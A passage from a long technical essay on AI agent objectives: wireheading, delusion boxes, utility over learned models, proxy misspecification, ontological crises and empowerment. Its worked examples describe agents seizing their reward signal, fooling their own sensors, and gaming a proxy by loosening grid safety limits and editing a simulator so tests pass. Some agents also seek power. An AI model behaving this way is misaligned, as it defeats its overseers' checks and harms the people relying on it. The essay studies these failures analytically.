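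Whether an agent is biased towards the distal hypothesis depends on what it has seen. For an agent that has only observed chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far shorter hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell in that computer. If the difference is 30 bits and the other numbers in the illustration stay the same, the test becomes worthwhile only after more than ten billion steps. A household robot, by contrast, needs a model of the room to do its job. Since the button is in the room, the button hypothesis adds very little to that model.

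An agent with a short planning horizon has less time to make up for any reward it loses by running a test. The robot in the illustration wouldn't press the button if it cared only about the next 20 steps. Cohen had earlier designed an agent that plans only to the end of an episode, during which it and its human operator stay sealed in a room together. This design is also meant to prevent the agent from controlling its reward, because the agent can't affect anything outside the room until the episode is over. Developers could also stop the agent from learning after training, since an agent that can't learn has no use for a test. Each of these designs lacks something a developer may want, such as long-term planning or the ability to adapt to a new house.

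In the best-known objection, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that it doesn't follow that the trained agent wants reward. The agent might come to care about tidy rooms instead. It could then think of the button hypothesis without wanting to act on it, much as someone can believe that a drug would feel better than anything they have known and refuse it because it would change what they care about.

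Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early rewards to work out what each game rewards and then do more of that. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would try it elsewhere too. He also thinks humans are poor evidence for Turner's view, because many human desires are inborn rather than products of reinforcement. Defenders of the view answer that it already allows for inborn reward circuits in the brain.

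Turner's objection doesn't affect AIXI, whose equation maximises only reward. It applies to trained systems, where nobody writes down the agent's goal and reward influences that goal only indirectly. Even so, Quintin Pope, who shares Turner's view, thinks such a system would probably want to control the button, to prevent anyone from using it to change the system's values.

Cohen's video-game argument is strong for agents that must learn a new task from reward while doing it, but weaker for an agent whose training is over and whose task never changes.

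### Hibbard's utility over a learned model

The replies to the delusion box try to make the agent's utility depend on the world itself. (An alternative by Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the reward but has the agent use it as evidence about the right utility function.)

Hibbard proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the states of things in that model. He starts from the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He bases this belief on a mental model built from his observations, and he wouldn't want a delusion that made the model wrong.

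In one of his examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. The agent normally observes this variable, but it can replace the observation with any value it chooses, which amounts to a simple delusion box. At each step the agent guesses the variable's value at the next step, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right.

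The agent first has to learn that a variable in the environment is different from its observation of that variable. It can learn this by overriding the observation for a step or two and then stopping. The old value usually comes back, so something in the environment must have stored it. The agent's model therefore needs a variable for the stored value, separate from the observation, and Hibbard's utility function refers to that variable.

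If the agent keeps watching, it knows the next value on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it on the other. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it permanently overrides its observations, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the box alone. If its utility had depended on whether its guess matched the observation, it could have set the observation to "true", guessed "true" every time and scored 1.

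Hibbard's agent avoids the box because it needs accurate information to do well. This motive depends on the environment remaining partly unpredictable. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, the agent gains nothing from further observation or from deceiving itself.

Under this proposal, the tidy-room robot has no reason to hold a photograph in front of its lens. Its model includes the photograph, the lens and the toys, so the robot predicts that the toys will still be on the floor behind the picture. This works only because the robot infers the state of the room from its actions as well as its images. If it used only the latest images and forgot that it had put the photograph there, it would conclude that the room was tidy. The robot also has no reason to press the button, unless the designer's definition of tidiness mentions it.

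Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function either. One assumption is that the environment can't read or change the agent's program. But a physical robot stores its program on chips that are part of the environment, so a fault or a person tampering with them could change it.

The agent's model can also be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem. A robot that mistakes the toddler's rabbit for a soft toy will shut it in the cupboard and record a gain in utility. Hibbard describes his results as a demonstration by examples, without a proof that some broad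 class of agents avoids self-delusion.

### Mennen's utility over programs

AIXI already considers every program that might be generating its percepts. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen proposes applying the utility function directly to these programs. He moves the score inside the sum over programs, so that the next action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1\ldots o_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

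The utility *u* now depends on the agent's actions and a program *q* that describes a possible world. Together these determine everything that happens in that world, including what the agent never observes. The robot's utility can therefore depend on toys in a closed cupboard.

Suppose two programs have produced the same images so far. In one, which is 10 bits long, the toys are in the cupboard and the utility is 1. In the other, which is 12 bits long, they are under the bed and the utility is 0.2. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the robot's expected utility is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.84. A utility function over images couldn't distinguish the two cases. If the robot holds up a photograph, every program that models the room correctly still contains toys on the floor, and a utility function over programs can score it by where the toys are.

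Mennen writes that with this formulation "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". Heinisch, whose proposal he was answering, showed that the new form doesn't by itself change what the agent can be made to do. Any utility function over programs can be turned into an ordinary utility function over histories by giving each history the weighted average utility of the programs that fit it, which is 0.84 in the example. An agent with this new function chooses exactly the same actions. Heinisch still leaned towards Mennen's version because it is easier to approximate. To get the average, one must divide by the total weight of the programs, which nobody can compute exactly, so estimates of the average may rise and fall even if estimates of each program's utility only rise.

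The protection against wireheading must therefore come from the particular function that the designer writes. Heinisch pointed out that the designer still has to say which combinations of programs and actions contain a delusion box, or at least score them correctly. Mennen's equation allows the designer to include a judgement about the real state of the room, but the designer has to supply that judgement.

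### How would the designer find the room in the program?

In Hibbard's approach, the designer describes the target in advance, and the agent must find it in the model it learns. The description might be a text, a set of images or a table of numbers. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. For the tidy-room robot, the designer might supply photographs of toys and the sentence "the toys are in the cupboard". Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can match such descriptions to structures in a model, but doesn't say how it would work.

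The match between a description and the agent's model can fail. In Hibbard's simple examples, "the environment variable that is observed" fits exactly one variable. But the photographs of toys might fit nothing in the robot's model, or they might fit both the toys and the pictures of toys on the toddler's wallpaper. If nothing fits, Hibbard's agent either fails or keeps exploring for something that does. He accepts that the approach requires some prior knowledge of the environment. But he thinks a reward signal does too, since a designer who relies on one already knows that something in the environment will accurately indicate what the agent should do.

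Mennen's designer has a harder task, because the utility function must score every program before the robot has learned anything. One program might list the pieces of furniture and their positions. Another might simulate atoms and never represent a toy as a single object. A third might compute the camera images by a compressed method in which no part of its memory corresponds to the floor. All three can predict the same images. In Mennen's account, the function computes everything that happens in a program and scores how desirable it is, which presupposes a way of recognising a tidy room in any of them.

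A program can predict what the camera shows without representing the toys well. AIXI weights programs by their length and keeps those that reproduce its percepts. Nothing in this process favours programs that are accurate about the things the household cares about but the camera can't see. The true world might not even be among the programs. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that physically contained it would be too, and the agent would be evaluating approximations that it had selected for predicting its percepts.

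The designer could assign a utility of 0 to every program in which the function finds no toys. Those programs would then not affect the robot's choices, since all actions would score the same in them. If they held 99.9 per cent of the weight, the robot would choose its actions using only the remaining 0.1 per cent, and would tidy a room that it was almost certain didn't exist. The designer could instead score those programs by the images they produce, but then the robot would again have a reason to hold a photograph in front of the lens.

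## Why can designers not assign a value to every state?

A robot with 10 possible actions and 100 possible percepts has 1,000 combinations of action and percept at each step. There are a million possible histories of two steps and 10⁶⁰ of 20 steps. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table with a utility for every 20-step history would take about ten billion Earths, even if each entry fitted on a single atom. A camera makes the numbers far larger. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions that the screen of an old Atari video game has 210 × 160 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10 to the power 10,114 possible screens, each of them a different percept.

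The designer therefore needs a rule that calculates the utility of any history. Such rules exist for some goals. Nobody could list all possible games of chess, but a few pages of rules determine who has won each one. So although there are too many histories to list in a table, a short rule for what a household wants could still exist.

Very few utility functions have a short rule. There are 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ ways to sort the 20-step histories into good and bad, and programs of up to a trillion bits can express fewer than 2 to the power of a trillion and one of them. A designer has to hope that the household's preferences are among these rare exceptions and that she can find the program.

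### Can people write the rule down?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also begins by saying that designers cannot list every possible world and give each a value, and then considers what a rule would have to contain. Programmers who want a machine to promote happiness must define happiness, then define the terms in that definition, and continue until only mathematical operations and the contents of the computer's memory remain. Even programmers who think pleasure is the only good must decide which physical processes produce it, and whether two identical brains in the same state have twice as much pleasure as one. Bostrom thinks we overlook how complex our goals are for the same reason we overlook how much processing vision takes, which is that seeing feels effortless.

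Hibbard begins with rules in ordinary language, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow a human to come to harm. A robot police officer that sees a hitman aiming at a victim breaks this law whether or not it shoots the hitman. Hibbard replaces the law with a numerical value for each outcome. The hitman and the victim can each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, so there are nine outcomes, with values from 0, if both die, to 1, if neither is hurt. With his illustrative probabilities, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and not shooting has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

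Designers can assign values to nine outcomes, but Hibbard doubts that people could write rules covering everything they value. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard also points to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on linguists' rules, because language has too many special cases for rules to cover. He concludes that machines should learn human values statistically.

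The comparison with translation supports Hibbard's doubts about handwritten rules better than it supports learning, because translation programs can learn from many human translations, but nobody has a similar collection of correct scores for whole histories. Hibbard also acknowledges that learning human values accurately requires a powerful AI, which is a problem because a powerful AI should already have those values.

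*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and claims that a mathematical utility function can't capture human values at all, because our sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. But a function can take context into account and combine any number of mechanisms. If the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice, a utility function for them exists, however hard it may be to write. If the mechanisms give a person inconsistent preferences, the inconsistency, not the complexity, prevents any single function from fitting them.

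### How independence reduces the work

Decision analysts help people make choices with many competing considerations, such as where to build an airport. The standard account of their methods is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Keeney and Raiffa describe each outcome by its *attributes*, such as cost, noise and safety, and look for conditions under which a person can evaluate the attributes separately.

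Suppose the supervisor of the tidy-room robot describes an evening by 30 attributes that are each either present or absent. These give 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible outcomes. If each attribute contributes to utility independently, she needs only 30 weights:

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{30}w_i\,x_i.$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if attribute *i* is present and 0 otherwise. She can find each attribute's weight with a gamble, as she did for the heap of toys. This time the certain option is an evening with only that attribute, and the gamble gives her an evening with either all 30 attributes or none.

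The formula is valid only if her preferences satisfy *additive independence*, which means that when she compares gambles, she cares only about the probability of each attribute and not about which attributes occur together.

Preferences about a pair of shoes can violate additive independence. Suppose one gamble gives an equal chance of finding both shoes in the rack or neither, and another gives an equal chance of finding only the left shoe or only the right. Each shoe has a 0.5 probability of being in the rack under either gamble, so additive independence requires a person to be indifferent between them. But one shoe is almost useless, so she prefers the first gamble. If a pair has a utility of 1, a single shoe 0.1 and no shoes 0, the gambles have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Adding a weight of 0.1 for each shoe would give the pair a utility of only 0.2.

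She can correct this by adding a number for the pair, here 0.8, that counts only when both shoes are present. There are 435 pairs among 30 attributes, so a utility function with a weight for each attribute and a number for each pair needs 465 numbers. Including a number for every group of three adds another 4,060. Some preferences depend on even larger groups. If the attributes are the pieces of a 30-piece jigsaw and she wants only the complete picture, no set of numbers for single pieces and pairs can express that.

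Keeney and Raiffa also use a weaker condition, *utility independence*, under which her preferences among gambles on some attributes stay the same whatever the levels of the others. If this holds for every group of attributes, a single constant *k* accounts for all the interactions:

$$1+k\,u(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{30}(1+k\,w_i\,x_i).$$

For the shoes alone, *k* is 80, since (1 + 80 × 0.1)² = 81 = 1 + 80 × 1. She can calculate *k* from the weights, so she still has to supply only 30 numbers. But her preferences violate even this condition, because she wants the heating on when the window is shut and off when it is open.

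Hibbard's nine values happen to be additive. Each improvement in the victim's condition adds 0.4, and each improvement in the hitman's adds 0.1. The hitman's survival therefore adds the same value whether or not he has killed his victim. A designer who thinks the killing should change the value of his survival would need to specify more than these two numbers.

### Asking only the useful questions

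Even 465 questions about gambles are too many for most people, and a robot may not need all the answers to make a particular decision. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr start with a probability distribution over the person's unknown utility function, perhaps learned from similar people. Their program calculates how much each possible question would improve the decision on average. It asks the best one, updates the distribution and repeats until the expected loss from acting immediately is small enough.

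For example, suppose a robot can either put away all the toys or spare the toddler's half-built tower. It knows that putting everything away has a utility of 0.6, but sparing the tower could have a utility of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average for sparing the tower is 0.5, so without asking, the robot puts everything away. It could ask whether the supervisor would rather keep the tower than take a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best possible evening and a 0.3 chance of the worst. She says yes only if the tower's utility is 0.8. The robot spares the tower if she says yes and clears it away otherwise, for an average utility of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.67. Learning the tower's exact utility would not raise this average any further.

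If the robot asked the same question with a 0.3 chance, the average would be only about 0.63. Asking which box she prefers for the crayons would be worth nothing here, because no answer could change what the robot does with the tower.

Choosing one question at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a second plan has a utility of 1 if the supervisor tolerates both the tower and crayons on the table, and 0 otherwise. She tolerates each with probability 0.5, independently. If the robot learns only that she tolerates the tower, the plan is worth 0.5, which is still less than the 0.6 from putting everything away, so the answer doesn't change its decision. If it learns both answers, it can use the plan in the quarter of cases where it works, and its average rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Craig Boutilier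 therefore plans the questions as a sequence, weighing the cost of asking against the value of all the decisions that may follow. (A POMDP is a planning problem in which the planner can't observe the full state, and here the hidden part is the person's utility function.)

Both methods assume that she has a stable utility function, that her answers reveal it at least approximately, and that the prior includes it. Boutilier and colleagues later developed methods that work without a prior, by choosing the option whose maximum possible loss compared with the best alternative is smallest. In the first example, putting everything away loses at most 0.2 and sparing the tower at most 0.4, so the robot puts everything away. None of these methods can generate a question about an attribute missing from the description of the outcomes.

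### What does a missing attribute cost?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose utility function leaves out some of what its principal cares about. Each state has *L* attributes, and the principal always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The principal gives the robot a *proxy* utility function based on fewer than *L* attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until it can't increase its proxy utility any further.

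In one example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four values. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure.

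In an illustrative case, revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. If the system raises the first two evenly and lowers the others evenly, total utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The system continues past this point because its proxy, the sum of revenue and quality, is still rising. If no attribute can fall below 0, it ends with revenue and quality at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at 0. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but total utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

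Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which the principal can end up arbitrarily badly off, since a minimum isn't always a disaster. The first is that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad for the principal. This holds if, for example, extra revenue becomes less and less useful while extra losses of diversity remain harmful. It fails if utility and resource use are both simple sums, because the system can then exchange diversity for revenue indefinitely without changing the total. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing any continuous proxy that omits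 at least one attribute and increases with each one it includes eventually pushes utility below any chosen level.

The theorem assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, which isn't always true in a household. If a calm toddler makes tidying easier, a robot whose only goal is tidiness has a reason to keep the toddler calm, at least until it finds a quicker way to tidy. The harm also depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If the robot's objective omits the houseplants, it can at worst kill them all, but omitting people's safety allows far more damage.

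Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this requires the robot to recognise effects on things the designer never mentioned. In the second, the principal regularly replaces the proxy with one that covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently benefits her most. In the website example, she would start with revenue and engagement quality and stop when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to react and never wastes resources. If it could waste them, it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and switching it off at once would give the principal the best outcome she could guarantee.

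A proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot gets a reward of 100 for each room it tidies but can tidy only one every 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. If the designer also gives it 1 for each step it spends holding the broom, the robot does best by holding the broom for ever.

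In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a consideration by the wrong quantity, and others measured it over too small an area. In one case, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars well. Larger networks did worse on the true goal because they learned to stop cars from joining, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the other cars waiting. These simulations are small, but they show that a designer who tests a proxy on a weak agent can be wrong about what a stronger one will do.

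### How much does a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes but not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the policy that scores highest on it.

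The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. In the first, the agent follows the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with a randomly initialised neural network, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world roughly as it was. In the second, a highly capable agent maximises a reward function containing no information about what the designer wants. It could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, which would probably be much worse. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold *V*† between these baselines.

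The main theorem says that if the agent's expected performance is at least *V*†, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\big(V^{\dagger}\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, *V̄* and *σ̄* are the average and standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. *D* measures the difference between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the two numbers in brackets, and it is large when acceptable outcomes are rare. *p* is an upper limit on the probability, averaged across environments, that a capable agent is able to bring about any particular outcome.

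The division by *p* is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If the agent can bring about only one outcome in a thousand, the designer has to identify about a thousand acceptable outcomes before one of them is likely to be achievable.

If the threshold is 0.5, the second number in the brackets is one in a million and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 9 bits and the bound is about 9 billion bits. A phone can store that much, but a supervisor who can only say yes or no would have to answer at least 9 billion questions.

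Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far higher. In their example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid. They suggest that one outcome, a complete record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. This may overstate the requirement, because the formula depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some acceptable outcome, and most details in a log file don't affect whether the grid delivers power.

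The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learned that a tidy room with a red ball in the cupboard is good would learn nothing about the same room with a blue ball. Marklund and colleagues relax this by dividing outcomes into groups that share a reward, while keeping the groups independent of one another. They argue that the bound stays high if all outcomes in a group are possible in the same environments. This condition is plausible for small groups, but a broad group such as "the grid works and nobody is hurt" contains so many outcomes that a capable agent can usually achieve one of them. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a few broad categories capture what the designer cares about. The proofs also assume that the rewards are unrelated to what is achievable.

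The account of how a capable agent goes wrong is easier to accept than the estimate of bits. Suppose the proxy for the grid counts outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the limits, then change the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid both tricks once somebody thinks of them, but she can't list every trick in advance. An incompetent agent would be less dangerous because it couldn't get its code accepted.

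A weaker agent can even be useful with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some limit on optimisation give a better result than the first baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies have better results than others. Their proof limits optimisation by penalising the agent for moving far from an initial policy, much as developers of language models keep a model close to its earlier version during training. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants after it starts to act, which the theorem excludes by assuming a fixed proxy. The theorem also doesn't directly cover an AI system that developers train for a while and then deploy without further learning, because such a system no longer explicitly maximises the proxy.

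### When the list of states changes

A rule that scores states or attributes depends on a particular description of the world, and an agent that learns may replace that description with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the old utility function no longer applies. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, after *ontology*, the set of things and states in a model. An agent that cares only about its percepts avoids the problem because the set of possible percepts stays the same, but it is prone to wireheading.

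De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into the old one and using the old utility. The translation φ can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to either of two old states with probability 0.5 each. Its utility is then the average of their utilities. A second translation, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse, goes from old states to new ones.

The agent chooses the two translations so that each model can predict the behaviour of the other. For every action, it should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the next state there, translate the result back and get roughly what the new model predicts. The translated states should also produce the same observations. If *T* gives the probabilities of the next state after action *x*, *A* gives the probabilities of observations, and 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, the agent minimises

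$$\sum_x D(T^x_1\|\phi^{-1}T^x_0\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T^x_0\|\phi T^x_1\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

*D* again measures the difference between probability distributions, now added up over all states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation in the terms for observations, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows his description in words.)

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the best translations from ten random starting points, and the best result was approximately this:

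| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third old cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last cell of each corridor looks like a right end, so the observations determine which cells are the ends. The agent still walks to the right end, as one would hope. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, and there the agent moves to the fourth cell.

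The middle cell has no exact counterpart among the old cells. If it corresponded only to the old second cell, a step left would take the agent to the left end, but the real corridor has another cell in between. Matching it only to the old third cell causes the same problem on the right. The program's mapping is a compromise between the two, which makes the predictions poor. After a step right from the middle, the translated model assigns a probability of only about 0.36 to the correct cell and about 0.5 to the right end, which is two steps from the middle.

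De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only when both models have a finite number of states and share the same actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also ignores the names of states and uses only their structure. If a family heirloom and a cheap copy look and behave alike in both models, the translation may swap them, even though the family cares which is which.

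A perfect translation could still preserve a preference that people would want to change. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that landowners owned everything above their land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have made every flight a trespass on thousands of properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. A utility function that penalises anyone who crosses a property without permission does not include these reasons, so an agent that translated it faithfully would count each flight as thousands of violations.

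## Can an agent's reward arise without an outside evaluator?

Describing a household's wishes may take more information than any designer can supply, so some researchers have looked for goals that don't need such a description. An agent might base its goal on its own beliefs, for example by seeking whatever it can't yet predict. A search might test many rewards and keep the one that works best, much as evolution did for animals. Or the agent might have no separate reward and act to make its own predictions come true.

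### Seeking knowledge

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, the one with no lasting use for a delusion box, doesn't need a teacher. Orseau describes it as halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, which acts to collect rewards. In the notation of *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), its two original versions use the utilities

$$u_{\text{Square}}(x_{1:t})=-\xi(x_{1:t}),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(x_{1:t})=-\log\xi(x_{1:t}).$$

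Here *x* is the history up to step *t*, and ξ is the probability that the agent's mixture assigns to it. Both utilities are higher for less probable histories, so the agent seeks surprises.

Suppose the tidy-room robot has never opened a certain drawer and thinks it equally likely to be full or empty. If it stays still, it can predict its next image with certainty. If only the next percept counts, staying has a Shannon utility of 0 and opening the drawer has a utility of 1 bit. The Square utilities are −1 for staying and −0.5 for opening. Both versions of the robot open the drawer, and neither has any reason to open it again. The utilities differ mainly for very improbable percepts. A percept with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a Shannon utility of 10 bits, but the Square utility never exceeds zero.

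Surprise is a good measure of learning if every hypothesis is deterministic, because a percept can then be improbable only if many hypotheses predicted something else, and the percept rules those hypotheses out. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the Shannon agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of its policy, measured by its own utility, approaches the best achievable value. AIXI has no such guarantee. The bad prior that kept the AIXI robot in its dock would give a knowledge-seeking robot a reason to leave, since leaving would show which hypothesis was true.

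An agent can be surprised by noise without learning anything from it. Suppose the room has a television showing static, with 1,024 equally likely patterns. Even after the robot has learned everything about the static, each new image gives the Shannon agent 10 bits of reward. The drawer gives it 1 bit, only once, so the robot watches television forever.

Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replace surprise with *information gain*, which measures how much a percept changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. Its expected value for the next percept is

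$$H(\xi)-\sum_{\nu}w_{\nu}H(\nu),$$

where *H* is the average surprise, *w* is the agent's current belief in each hypothesis ν, and the sum is the noise that the agent would still expect if it knew which hypothesis was true. For the static, this is 10 − 10 = 0. For the drawer, it is 1 − 0 = 1, so the robot opens the drawer. The second term is always zero when the hypotheses are deterministic, so there the Shannon agent already does the right thing.

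Orseau et al. show that the new agent avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), knowledge-seeking agents can learn these predictions because they can concentrate entirely on exploration. AIXI, by contrast, has to give up some exploration to collect reward.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presents knowledge-seeking as a way to remove an agent's dependence on external rewards or utility functions. Knowledge-seeking removes the need for a supervisor to give rewards, but the designer still chooses the utility function. Two robots with the same beliefs can behave differently in front of a television because their designers chose different utility functions. A designer must also choose the prior, the planning horizon and the sensors.

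None of these choices makes the robot care about the household, so it may drop a vase to see how it breaks. It values a bit of information about what frightens the toddler exactly as much as a bit about the crumbs under the fridge.

### Does a universal agent seek control?

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Formally, it is the most information the agent's next *k* actions can carry about the outcome. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart.

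A robot with four possible moves can reach four places in one step from the middle of the floor, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall, which leaves three outcomes and about 1.58 bits. With a flat battery, its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximised empowerment would stay out of corners and keep its battery charged without any reward for doing so.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that universal agents already pursue empowerment. They start from Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions with a mixture of policies, written ζ, in which a policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will go on to act as predicted, so it doesn't search through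 all possible plans.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to this rule that compares ζ with the best policy, π\*. They then show that the same comparison appears in a standard estimate of empowerment:

$$\text{variational empowerment}=I(\text{actions};\text{outcomes})-\sum D(\pi^{*}\|\zeta).$$

Here *I* is the information that actions carry about outcomes, and *D* is the difference between the policies ζ and π\*. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\* and *D* goes to zero. The paper concludes that the agent maximises its empowerment.

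The formula doesn't support so strong a conclusion. When *D* shrinks, the estimate of the agent's control rises towards its actual control, *I*, but *I* need not change. Suppose the rewards make it best for a robot to stay in a corner. The robot can learn to predict itself perfectly, which brings *D* to zero, but it can still reach only three outcomes from there.

The added term's weight, λ, is positive in one part of the paper and negative in another. A positive λ penalises the actions that the best policy takes more often than ζ predicts. With λ at zero, the agent is the original Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and they assume that computation is unlimited and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. They show that one term in a learning rule can be read as part of an empowerment estimate, but not that universal agents seek control for its own sake.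 The agent they describe still depends on a reward from outside.

Their warning about power is more plausible for an agent deliberately built to maximise empowerment. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, such an agent prefers the one where it can do more. An agent that maximises long-term reward would often choose the same region, because options may pay off later. They add that even an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity might seek power. A household robot built to maximise empowerment might object to its supervisor closing a door.

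### Searching for a good reward

Evolution gave animals rewards without anyone describing what they should want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turn this process into an optimisation problem. They distinguish an agent's reward from its *fitness*, a score for its whole life, such as the number of meals it eats. The agent learns to maximise its reward and never sees its fitness. An outer search then looks for the reward function whose learners achieve the highest fitness:

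$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

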